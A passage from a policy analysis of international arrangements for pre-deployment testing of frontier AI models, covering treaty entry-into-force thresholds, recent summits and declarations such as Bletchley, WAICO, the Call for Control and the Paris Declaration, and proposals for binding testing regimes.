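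The 55% clause solves that problem by making the United States indispensable. The American share of computing power is far above 45%, so the agreement could not enter into force without the United States even if every other country ratified it. This has the same effect as a list of required states that names only the United States. If the United States did ratify, any nine other states would be enough, however little computing power they had. The same percentage gave no single state a veto under Kyoto or Paris, because emissions are much less concentrated than computing power.

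Lowering the threshold does not help much. It would have to be 28% or less to remove the American veto, and at exactly 28% every other country, including China, would have to ratify. For the treaty to enter into force without either country, the threshold would have to be 18% or less. Even a 10% threshold would require ratification by states with more than half of the computing power outside the United States and China, and the European Union had only about 5% of the world total in 2025 (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*). A threshold that willing states could meet alone would also do nothing to bring in a host state.

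Of the three clauses, only the named list guarantees that the treaty would not take effect without both host states. It would assure American and Chinese developers that their competitors in the other country had accepted the same duties. But it also gives each of the ten named states a veto, including states that matter much less to testing. India has 1.6% of global computing power, according to a Hindi-language explainer from the Indian news outlet ABP Live, but as a named state it could block the treaty just as the United States could. The list would also become outdated if an important developer appeared in an unlisted country.

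Drafters who want both the United States and China to join should name only those two states in the entry-into-force condition. If they need only one, they could instead require ratification by at least one state that hosts a frontier developer. Neither the United States nor China could then block the treaty if the other was willing to join. Testers could use the treaty to get access to at least some unreleased models, though the host that joined might worry about giving its rival an advantage.

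### Whose computing power counts

Kyoto's drafters could use official emissions figures for a fixed year, but AI computing power has no equivalent official record, and countries' shares depend on what one counts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI reported that China had 15% in May 2025 by an older measure, the performance of large computing clusters. Smuggling adds uncertainty. Epoch AI's estimates for chips smuggled into China through 2025 range from the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips.

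None of this affects the American veto under the 55% clause, since the American share is around 70% or more by these measures. But it could determine whether China has a veto under a stricter clause. With a 90% threshold, China could block the treaty if its share were 15%, but not if it were 10% or 5%.

Rented computing power is another difficulty. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) warns that a computer's location does not necessarily determine who uses it, because customers can reach it remotely. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that Chinese companies get roughly a fifth of their computing power this way. If a Chinese developer trains a model on computers in Malaysia, a clause based on location counts that computing power as Malaysia's, although Malaysia may have no authority over the developer. Pre-deployment testing depends on the developer, so a clause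 that counts developers would suit it better than one that counts chips.

The United States can also influence the figures through its export controls. In November 2026 it began requiring licences to supply chips to foreign data centres that rent more than a small amount of computing power to Chinese companies. If a treaty used current shares, American export policy could help decide whether the other states reached the threshold. The trend is already against them, because the United States received 78% of the computing power added in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI figures reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). The drafters could avoid this by fixing the shares at a past date and listing them in a table attached to the treaty.

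### When a necessary state leaves

An entry-into-force condition normally has to be met only once. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty does not end just because it later has fewer parties than it needed to enter into force, unless the treaty says otherwise. The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice, and the agreement has stayed in force for the others. If the United States ratified a testing treaty and then left, the remaining parties would still be bound, even if they had joined only because it did.

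They could protect themselves by agreeing that the most expensive duties apply only while at least one host state is a party. A notice period for withdrawal would also give them time to adjust. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recommends four months' notice for leaving a treaty that caps the computing power used to train AI, partly because one frontier data centre took only about four months to build. Finke is concerned that parties may need to leave quickly if an outsider starts to catch up. A testing treaty would not stop its parties from developing new models, so they could accept a longer period.

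## What groups of states have agreed on frontier AI testing

By mid-November 2026, no group of states had made a treaty specifically on testing frontier AI models. Governments had issued political statements and linked their testing institutes. Some had signed a treaty to set up an AI organisation in Shanghai, but the organisation's backers talk more about sharing the benefits of AI than about testing it.

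### The Bletchley Park testing plan

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. On the first day, 28 countries, including the United States, China and India, and the European Union issued the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories said that developers of unusually powerful AI systems had a particularly strong responsibility for safety and named safety testing as one way to meet it, but they did not assign any testing to governments. The Logic reported that nearly 30 governments also agreed to set up a scientific network to monitor the field. Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, acknowledged that there was no agreement on how, when or even whether the risks would materialise.

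The next day, a smaller group discussed who should test the models. Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU agreed on a testing plan with leading developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. China and India were not part of the plan.

The governments and companies accepted that frontier models need testing before and after deployment. Each government recognised its growing role in making sure that outside evaluators test models developed in its country, under its own law. The governments also planned to build public testing teams and to share results, where this was safe, with other countries where a model would be deployed.

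This plan suited the host states. If the United States tested American models, Canada or Japan could learn the results without access to the models. But they would have to trust the American tests, and the US government would decide which results were safe to share.

The plan had no legal force. Britain published it as the chair's statement of the conclusions of a session, and the participants only recognised roles and described plans. Other states had no treaty to join, but they could still adopt the same approach.

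The smaller group got further than the larger one had the day before. China's absence may be one reason, but the group's members were also mostly allies, and several already wanted to test models themselves.

Companies made more definite promises at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen of them, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. Each company would set its own level, and the promises were voluntary. The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, had already asked developers to use both internal and independent external tests, in a voluntary code published in October 2023.

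### The network of AI safety institutes

Also in Seoul, the EU and the ten countries from the Bletchley testing plan agreed to connect their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that study and test advanced models. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco that November. Its initial members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy did not join separately from the EU.

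The members have used the network mainly to work out how to test models. For their first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had already released. They tested its academic knowledge, its ability to answer in several languages, and how often it made things up when summarising a text. They wanted to see how much small differences in method between institutes would change the results.

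A second exercise, led by Singapore, covered ten languages, including Swahili, Farsi and Telugu. The testers found that the models' safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and that people still had to check the work of AI systems used to grade the answers. In July 2025 members ran a third exercise on AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools. They tested whether agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud, and tested ways to measure agents' hacking ability.

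Exercises like these make it easier for governments to compare their results. The institutes can run them on released models without a host state's permission.

The United States and Britain went further with a memorandum in April 2024, under which their institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The developers, both American companies, supplied the models voluntarily, and neither institute could block a release.

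In December 2025 the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The name no longer contains the word "safety", which the British and American institutes had dropped from their own names earlier that year.

Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes Australia and Canada as founding members of the network. Australia did not plan to open its own institute until the first half of 2026, so a government can apparently join before it has one. The department also describes a memorandum between the two countries on exchanging evaluation methods and tools and jointly researching the risks of advanced AI. Neither the network nor the memorandum obliges a developer to submit a model.

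### Larger summits with less on testing

The summits after Seoul attracted more signatories but produced less on testing. In Paris in February 2025, 58 countries, including China and India, supported a statement on open, ethical AI that did not require any testing. The United States and Britain declined to sign. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* reports that US Vice President JD Vance warned against "excessive regulation", while the British government cited the national interest.

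India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries endorsed its declaration, including China and, this time, the United States and Britain. On safety, the declaration relied largely on voluntary, industry-led measures, which made it easier for the United States to sign.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the signatories, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries.

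According to Qianlong's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026), eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By 9 November China counted 38 founding members, so at least one other state had joined.

WAICO is the only one of these arrangements that rests on a treaty requiring ratification. The standing committee of China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, according to the decision published in Beijing Daily, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman called China the first to ratify. He said China would keep working to get the organisation running and that more countries were welcome.

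The organisation's purposes are broad. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that the members want AI to be "beneficial, safe and fair". *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, lists wider access to AI technologies and services as another objective. The Chinese spokesman said the organisation would focus on practical cooperation and on building the abilities of developing countries. None of these accounts mentions testing models before release.

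Ratifying the WAICO agreement would legally bind Brazil to the obligations of membership. According to published descriptions, these do not include testing AI models or asking China for access to them.

Xinhua's account of the agreement omits WAICO's voting rule and the number of ratifications required. The voting rule would determine whether a single member, such as Iran or Togo, could block a later testing programme.

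China's membership could eventually make WAICO useful for testing. China hosts many of the leading developers outside the United States, and a testing programme supported by the Chinese government could give foreign testers access to their unreleased models. Testers can already examine some released models without anyone's permission, because several Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

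KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the conference following the signing that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". That is an argument for letting every country take part, which is much less than giving every country a veto. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told the same conference that WAICO could become a leading institution. Two months later he signed a European-led call for mandatory testing, so governments do not have to choose one grouping.

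### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched that call on 21 September 2026. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 signatories: European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and 21 leaders or ministers from 20 countries. News reports that gave the number of countries as 21 may have counted Finland twice, because both its president and its prime minister signed.

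Thirteen of the 20 countries are at least partly in Europe: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Türkiye. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU*, lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the countries that are absent. Leaders of other countries may still endorse the Call.

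The Call is the most direct of these texts on testing. Its signatories want companies to adopt "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks. But they do not say who would make the testing mandatory, and no signatory promised a law or treaty to require it.

The signatories ask for less demanding steps from governments themselves. They want governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and give countries in all regions access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They also want UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model's capabilities cross a threshold.

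According to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. IAEA inspectors work under agreements with the states they inspect, so an AI agency on the same model could begin without the United States but would have no right to inspect American developers until the US government agreed.

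Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the Call is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds. In practice, it is useful as a list of governments that might be willing to negotiate, though their leaders have signed only a page of general aims and have not yet had to consider the cost of a laboratory or how the United States would react.

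### Who signed the Paris Declaration

On 9 November 2026 French President Emmanuel Macron held a video meeting with about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers. Arab48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي: فرنسا تقود اتفاقًا دوليًا* (2026) reports that leaders of eight other countries took part, as did US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, representatives of the UN and the OECD, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. The EU had no official representative there. The meeting produced the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security.

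Sources disagree about which states signed it. Arab48 lists six: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026) cites a Canadian government statement listing the same six, along with ten companies and four civil society groups. An official Dutch government page published on 10 November lists nine states, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

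The Dutch list of states is probably more complete. Leaders from all three additional countries attended the meeting, and the Canadian government said the list was open and would be updated. The three countries may have confirmed their support after France and Canada published their first lists, although the Dutch page gives 9 November as the date for all nine.

The Dutch page lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Canadian list also includes Sakana AI, a Japanese developer. BetaKit reports that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed. Five of the nine states had also signed the September Call. The other four, France, Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, had not been among its first signatories.

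### What the Paris signatories promised

The declaration is a single joint text, but its commitments differ between governments and developers. It also includes things the signatories recognise as important but do not commit to do.

| Who | What they commit or agree to do | What they only recognise or acknowledge |
|---|---|---|
| All signatories | Establish a common framework for evaluating models and managing risks; publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format; ensure compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise; share information and warnings | The value of better incident reporting, and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help |
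| Governments | Offer whistleblowers secure and confidential channels | The need for laws that make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders |
| Developers | Disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks; support independent evaluation where appropriate; build ways to shut models down; work on clear internal governance | The danger when users remove a model's safeguards, and the importance of internal monitoring and testing |

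The declaration refers to safety standards "across the model lifecycle", which could include the period before release. But it does not mention pre-deployment testing, and no developer promises to hand over a model before releasing it. The signatories cite the September Call approvingly but do not repeat its demand for mandatory testing.

Developers promise to support qualified independent evaluators only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in ways consistent with existing practices and arrangements. OpenAI could plausibly keep this promise by continuing the tests it already permits. If Norway asked for an unreleased model and OpenAI refused, Norway would have trouble showing that the refusal broke the declaration. Arab48's summary, based on a statement by the French presidency, says the participants agreed to subject advanced models to independent evaluation, which sounds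 firmer than the declaration's text.

The commitment to comply with safety standards has a similar gap. It's limited to standards that a national authority has set or recognised, and the declaration does not require an authority to set any. Developers in countries with demanding rules would have to meet those rules, which the law presumably requires already, while developers in other countries would get no new standard from the declaration.

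The signatories' promises on publishing results are more useful. They agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository, which could hold testing methods, risk assessments and the results of stress tests. A government without a testing institute could learn from Britain's work at little cost. But testers are most likely to keep secret the findings that would worry governments most, such as a model's ability to help make a biological weapon.

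Developers also promise to build mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, even during training and internal use, which goes beyond the usual focus on release. Governments do not promise in the text to check that these mechanisms work.

The developers acknowledge that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, carry the risk of abliteration, a technique for removing a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, but they do not commit to any particular action against it. They weigh the risk against the benefits of open models for research and innovation. This is unsurprising, since the signatories include Hugging Face and Mistral AI, which both support open models.

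The signatories read the declaration differently. According to Libnanews, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, while Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the expertise of the AI Security Institute. Both readings fit the text, in which the signatories call for a common framework but leave standards and oversight to national authorities.

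Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the declaration, so it contains a direct promise from American developers, which the September Call lacks. But the US government can still interfere with that promise, as it did that September when it asked two developers to withhold new models from Britain's testers.

Macron obtained stronger language on a narrower subject that same month. UA.News' *UAE and dozens of countries sign AI safety declaration for children* reports that the United Arab Emirates, Australia, Egypt, Germany, South Africa, Spain and others signed a declaration in France on protecting children. Macron said they agreed that no AI system should reach children without prior testing, assessment and authorisation. The signatories set a distant target of 2045 for concrete results, and the declaration covers products for children rather than frontier models as such.

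### What the United States, China and India have said

Michael Kratsios, the US president's science and technology adviser, told a UN Security Council debate in September 2025 that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control and global governance of AI. He repeated this position at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. That month the United States also voted against the membership of a new 40-person UN scientific panel on AI, but the General Assembly approved the panel by 117 votes to 2.

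The Security Council met again to discuss AI on 23 September 2026, two days after the launch of the Call. The Paris signatories include that meeting among the efforts they want to build on. The United States sent Bessent to the Paris discussions in November but did not sign the resulting document.

American officials object mainly to centralised control, an objection that does not rule out other cooperation on testing. The United States helped found the institutes' network and has tested models jointly with Britain. It would more easily accept a technical agreement on testing methods than an international body that could order tests of American models.

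China says it supports global governance, provided that developing countries take part. President Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 calls for tests based on a system's level of risk and supports discussing an international institution within the UN. It also opposes exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI development. Xi presented WAICO as a response to the Global South's call, according to KBC.

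China has not signed the September Call or the Paris Declaration, but like the Call it favours risk testing and a possible institution linked to the UN. China and the Call's signatories would disagree over details that neither the Call nor China's stated position settles, such as whether foreign testers could examine an unreleased Chinese model. China's general support for testing does not commit it to giving them access.

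India supports international cooperation but gives most weight to access to AI. Prime Minister Narendra Modi, who co-chaired the Paris summit of February 2025, called there for a shared effort on governance and standards to address risks and build trust. He also warned against leaving developing countries behind. India's national guidelines of November 2025 concluded that the country did not need a separate AI law for the time being and favoured voluntary measures.

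India did not join the Bletchley testing plan, nor did it join the Call or the Paris Declaration when they launched. It may be easier to win over than the United States, because its concern is partly about who benefits. A testing agreement that gave Indian institutes training, access to results and a share of the technical work would address that concern. Requiring a test before every release might still be more regulation than India wants at home.

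### Geneva and the G20 in 2027

Switzerland is due to host the next summit in the Bletchley series, in Geneva in 2027. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, the same year. Stanciuc reports that Burnham wants to use the presidency to broker a global AI agreement. Burnham has also promised to put AI at the forefront of G20 discussions.

Geneva's hosts could publish a statement on testing even if some states refused to sign it, as France did with its summit statement at Paris in 2025 when the United States and Britain refused. The G20 includes the United States, China and India, so an agreement there would cover the states that the Paris Declaration lacks. But the G20 normally works by consensus, so any one of those three could insist on removing mandatory testing from the text.

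Britain should therefore prepare for the G20 failing to agree on testing. It could seek an agreement among all the members on standards or incident reports, and a stronger promise on testing from a separate group of states.

### The agreements compared

The table gives each arrangement's participants at launch, except that WAICO's total is the Chinese government's count on 9 November 2026.

| Agreement | Participants | United States or China? | What it says on testing | Binding? | Can others join? |
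|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 1 November 2023 | 28 states and the EU | Both | Developers are responsible for safety, including through testing | No | No formal procedure |
| Bletchley testing plan, 2 November 2023 | 10 states, the EU and companies | United States | Test before and after deployment; governments support outside evaluation | No | No formal procedure |
| Institutes' network, November 2024 | 9 states and the EU | United States | Develop and compare methods through joint tests | No | Founders called themselves initial members |
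| WAICO agreement, 16 July 2026 | 38 founding states | China | No testing duty in the published descriptions | Yes, for states that ratify, once in force | Yes |
| Call for Control, 21 September 2026 | 20 states and the European Commission | Neither | Companies should adopt mandatory pre-deployment testing | No | Yes |
| Paris Declaration, 9 November 2026 | 9 states and 9 companies on the Dutch list | Neither | Common evaluation framework; developers support independent evaluation where appropriate | No | Yes |

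## Proposals for a binding testing regime among willing states

None of these agreements obliges a government to have frontier AI models tested before release. Several researchers and policy writers have proposed binding regimes that would. The proposals differ on who must join before the regime starts, who can stop it, what tests it requires and what happens to states that stay out, mainly because they rely on different kinds of pressure. Some would deny customers to developers, one would deny chips to states, and others depend on the United States and China agreeing first.

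### Certifying states instead of companies

In 2023 Robert Trager and others proposed that an international body certify whole countries, according to a review of proposed AI agreements by Scholefield and colleagues. The body, an International AI Organisation, would develop standards for regulating AI and check whether each state met them. The states would regulate the companies. A developer would need a licence to train a model above a certain size, and firms that rent out computing power could turn away developers without one.

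A certified state would also have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. Trager and others chose trade partly because of a study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, who found that treaties worked better when they concerned trade or finance and included ways to enforce them.

The effect of this rule depends on who joins first. In the ten-state case, suppose the seven willing states certify one another, while A and B require no testing and so get no certificate. The seven must then restrict trade in AI products with A and B, which host every frontier developer, and so cut their own companies off from the best models. If A and B join at the start, J has to adopt the standards or lose those models. Scholefield and colleagues similarly argue that if the United States and China adopted such an agreement, other states would have a powerful incentive to sign.

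Scholefield and colleagues don't mention a minimum membership or a voting rule for this organisation. They report that Trager and others thought states could cooperate this way without a treaty, much as governments already rely on the International Organization for Standardization. The new body could belong to the United Nations or be independent. Willing states would do better with an independent one, because they could write its decision rules themselves.

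Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, also starts from national regulation. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would monitor whether states' rules met its safeguards. To enforce this, a separate Secure Chips Agreement would bar states without a certified regime from importing the most advanced AI chips.

Under Belfield's proposal, a developer would notify its government before training a frontier model, and in time might have to submit a risk assessment or get approval. Independent testers, such as the AI safety institutes, would then examine the model. Regulators could eventually decide whether to authorise its release. If the results did not satisfy them, they could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. This would give governments the power to hold back a dangerous model, which they do not have under any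 of the existing voluntary arrangements.

Belfield expects the agency to develop gradually. It could grow out of the institutes' network and the AI summits, and he thinks the process may take years or decades. States could therefore begin without a founding treaty that every state had to ratify.

Withholding chips is a strong sanction because so few companies can supply them. Belfield points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the nuclear goods that exporting states jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But the United States hosts most of the developers and is one of the countries that control the chip supply, so the threat would not sway its government. It would affect China more, though China makes some chips itself and its companies rent computing power abroad.

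A core group without the United States would still have one important supplier, since the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Dutch government signed both the September Call and the Paris Declaration, but it could not use ASML's position freely. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*, American export rules also cover some chip-making equipment that foreign companies build with American technology.

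Belfield's plan also assumes that frontier models will keep needing enormous amounts of computing power. He accepts that the case for the plan would be much weaker if developers found far more efficient methods or learned to train a model across many separate sites.

### Middle powers and their markets

Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr propose a plan that could start without the United States or China. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises their Project Syndicate commentary. Middle powers, meaning influential states below the rank of superpower, would admit AI companies to their combined markets only if the companies met agreed safety requirements, including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent audits. The governments would also share testing facilities, strengthen their research institutes and set up common systems for reporting incidents.

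LaForge and Orr suggest India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the European Union as participants. Together these countries have a market that few developers would want to lose, but they have not agreed on testing. The initial signatories of the September Call for mandatory testing included South Africa and eight EU members, but none of the other four countries. More than 30 political leaders have since endorsed the Call, according to PYMNTS.

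EU members could not easily join a binding testing regime individually, because a new condition on sale would probably require an amendment to the AI Act. The EU would be the most valuable participant, but the need for an amendment might make it the slowest to join.

This kind of cooperation has attracted some interest. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has called for coalitions of like-minded countries to build and govern AI. LaForge and Orr want middle powers to arrive at the Geneva summit in June 2027 with a common safety agenda and clear limits that frontier developers must not cross.

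No outsider could legally block this plan, except through any claim under trade law. But a developer could refuse to sell in the participating countries, or its government could forbid it to. In June 2026 an American export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Brookings reports that Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the controls were lifted. Threatening to keep an untested model out of a market has less effect if the developer's government is prepared to withhold it anyway.

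A market condition might also cause testing to happen too late. If a developer released a model in the United States and applied to sell it in Japan three months later, Japanese testers would examine it before its release in Japan but after millions of Americans had started using it. Testing would precede any release only if the developer wanted to launch everywhere at once, or if the governments made early testing part of the condition.

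Leicht criticised this general approach in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, published before LaForge and Orr's commentary. He calls middle powers' pursuit of leverage and global governance unrealistic because the companies develop their systems in the United States and China. He accepts that rules on market entry do not formally regulate development, but says that developers cannot feasibly build a wholly separate product for each market. He would like safety advocates in middle powers to work instead on how their own countries use AI, which he considers neglected and achievable. A forum post summarising his argument, *Is safe AI development intractable for middle powers*, adds that he now considers the focus on development "actively harmful".

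Leicht's objection is convincing for a country such as Norway acting alone. It is weaker for a group that includes the European Union, which already makes evaluation a condition of selling there, although LaForge and Orr's plan would probably require more of developers than the AI Act does.

### A treaty that can order a pause

Scholefield and colleagues conclude their review by proposing a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would need the United States and China as members to be effective. They do not propose a number of ratifications for entry into force, so drafters would still have to decide whether to require both states to ratify before the treaty takes effect, which would give each a veto.

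Under a proposed treaty, AI safety institutes would set a threshold for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The institutes or other public bodies would test any model above the threshold at intervals during development, with access to its inner workings. If the institutes decided that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the member states would have to make sure its developer paused. The treaty is conditional in that developers could continue unless the tests gave a reason to stop.

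The proposal covers developers and cloud companies as well as models. Accredited private auditors would check whether a developer kept its systems secure and managed risk properly. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computing power each one used. Scholefield and colleagues would ideally include military models, which governments usually keep out of AI agreements.

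The proposals do not specify how the institutes would settle a disagreement. Suppose the American institute finds the risk from a new American model acceptable and the British institute does not. If one institute's finding is enough to require a pause, any one institute can stop any model. If all of them have to agree, the American institute can protect American developers by voting against a pause. A majority vote would avoid both problems, but the United States would then have to let foreign officials halt an American company's work.

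The institutes might not even have seen the same evidence. Scholefield and colleagues cite a study by Marta Ziosi and others, who expect that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country. The institutes would therefore have to recognise one another's results. This could leave the host state's institute with the main say over its developers, as under the Bletchley testing plan, but with a treaty duty to act on a bad result.

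Scholefield and colleagues propose no penalty for states that stay out. They think trade and a share of AI's benefits are the most promising incentives for joining.

### A ban led by the United States and China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies the risk of human extinction from AI, wants a much stricter treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, until developers can do so safely.

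The draft mainly limits training and uses testing to support those limits. States would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Belfield puts the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 20 times that limit. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval, and smaller ones would not. A coalition technical body could test models that members trained within these limits, mainly to check whether the limits were still low enough. Other governments might get a summary of the results, but no access to the model unless its owner agreed.

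The two founding states would have a great deal of control. An executive council, initially just the United States and China, would decide by consensus, and each could veto anything the technical body did. Suppose France joined, and the French developer Mistral AI wanted to train a model with 10²³ FLOP. Mistral would have to give the technical body its training code and supervised access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors would then visit the site, and either could refuse permission, a power France would not have over an American developer.

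Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement because it reflects who leads in AI, and they expect that the council might grow. Other members would still give up a lot. They could send the council suggestions, but it could amend the treaty without their agreement. A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to give up its large clusters of AI chips or make them permanently unusable. A middle power that joined to gain influence over American and Chinese developers might therefore end up with less influence over its own developers.

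MIRI's *Summary* covers all fifteen articles of the draft treaty but describes none on entry into force or on how other states would join. It presents the treaty as an agreement between the United States and China that others would join later, so seven willing states could not start it without those two countries.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the United States and China much less control. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council each have a seat on its 15-member council, but none has a veto. Eight votes could send inspectors to a suspicious American or Chinese data centre, whereas under the other draft each country could block an inspection of its own sites. Any party can still block an amendment to the main text by voting against it.

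The 15-seat version is fairer to other states, but the United States and China are less likely to sign it. A government that gives up building more powerful AI will want to be sure its rival has done the same, and it may not trust a majority of thirteen other states to check.

### Lowering the threshold over time

Both the Conditional AI Safety Treaty and MIRI's draft depend on a training-compute threshold, and researchers disagree widely about where to set it. Scholefield and colleagues list proposals ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. The choice greatly affects how many models are covered. Scher and colleagues estimated that 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, while MIRI puts the number above 10²⁵ FLOP at about 30.

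A fixed compute threshold also becomes less strict every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to about a third each year. At that rate, a model that once needed 10²⁴ FLOP would need only about 1.1 × 10²³ after two years, and a treaty that covered only models above 10²⁴ FLOP would no longer apply to it.

A fixed threshold becomes less effective as training becomes more efficient, so whoever can block a change to it can weaken the treaty by doing nothing. Scholefield and colleagues would leave revisions to the safety institutes but do not specify a voting rule. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could lower the limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. The draft also restricts research into more efficient training, partly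 to keep the limit effective for longer.

Drafters of a testing treaty could avoid this problem by making the threshold fall automatically, say by two-thirds a year, unless the parties voted to keep it. A state that blocked such a vote would then prevent the rules from being relaxed.

### What MIRI's draft would do to outsiders

MIRI's draft has by far the harshest rules for non-participants. They could own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence only under supervision. Members would control exports of chips and chip-making equipment, and could impose sanctions or visa bans. If a state still seemed about to build superintelligence, a member could sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, attack its data centres.

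A treaty among members could not make such an attack on an outsider lawful. Members may be able to agree not to treat one another's operations as acts of aggression, as the draft proposes, but an outsider keeps its rights under the UN Charter, which generally forbids the use of force. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Training a dangerous model is hard to describe as an armed attack, even if one accepts their view of where it could lead.

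Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but is not a member of the United Nations. It is also outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it accepts IAEA inspections under an arrangement with the agency and the United States. In their draft, Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI. A testing regime could use this method for any government that was willing to cooperate but could not, or would not, become a party.

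### Would the United States and China agree?

Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the AI security company Gladstone AI, told Liron Shapira in the interview *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that a treaty between the United States and China is a "non-starter". His reasons are that a treaty would need the US Senate's approval and that nobody yet has technology that could reliably show whether China had stopped. Harris expects the two presidents to negotiate directly, but only after an AI system has caused a disaster that kills many people.

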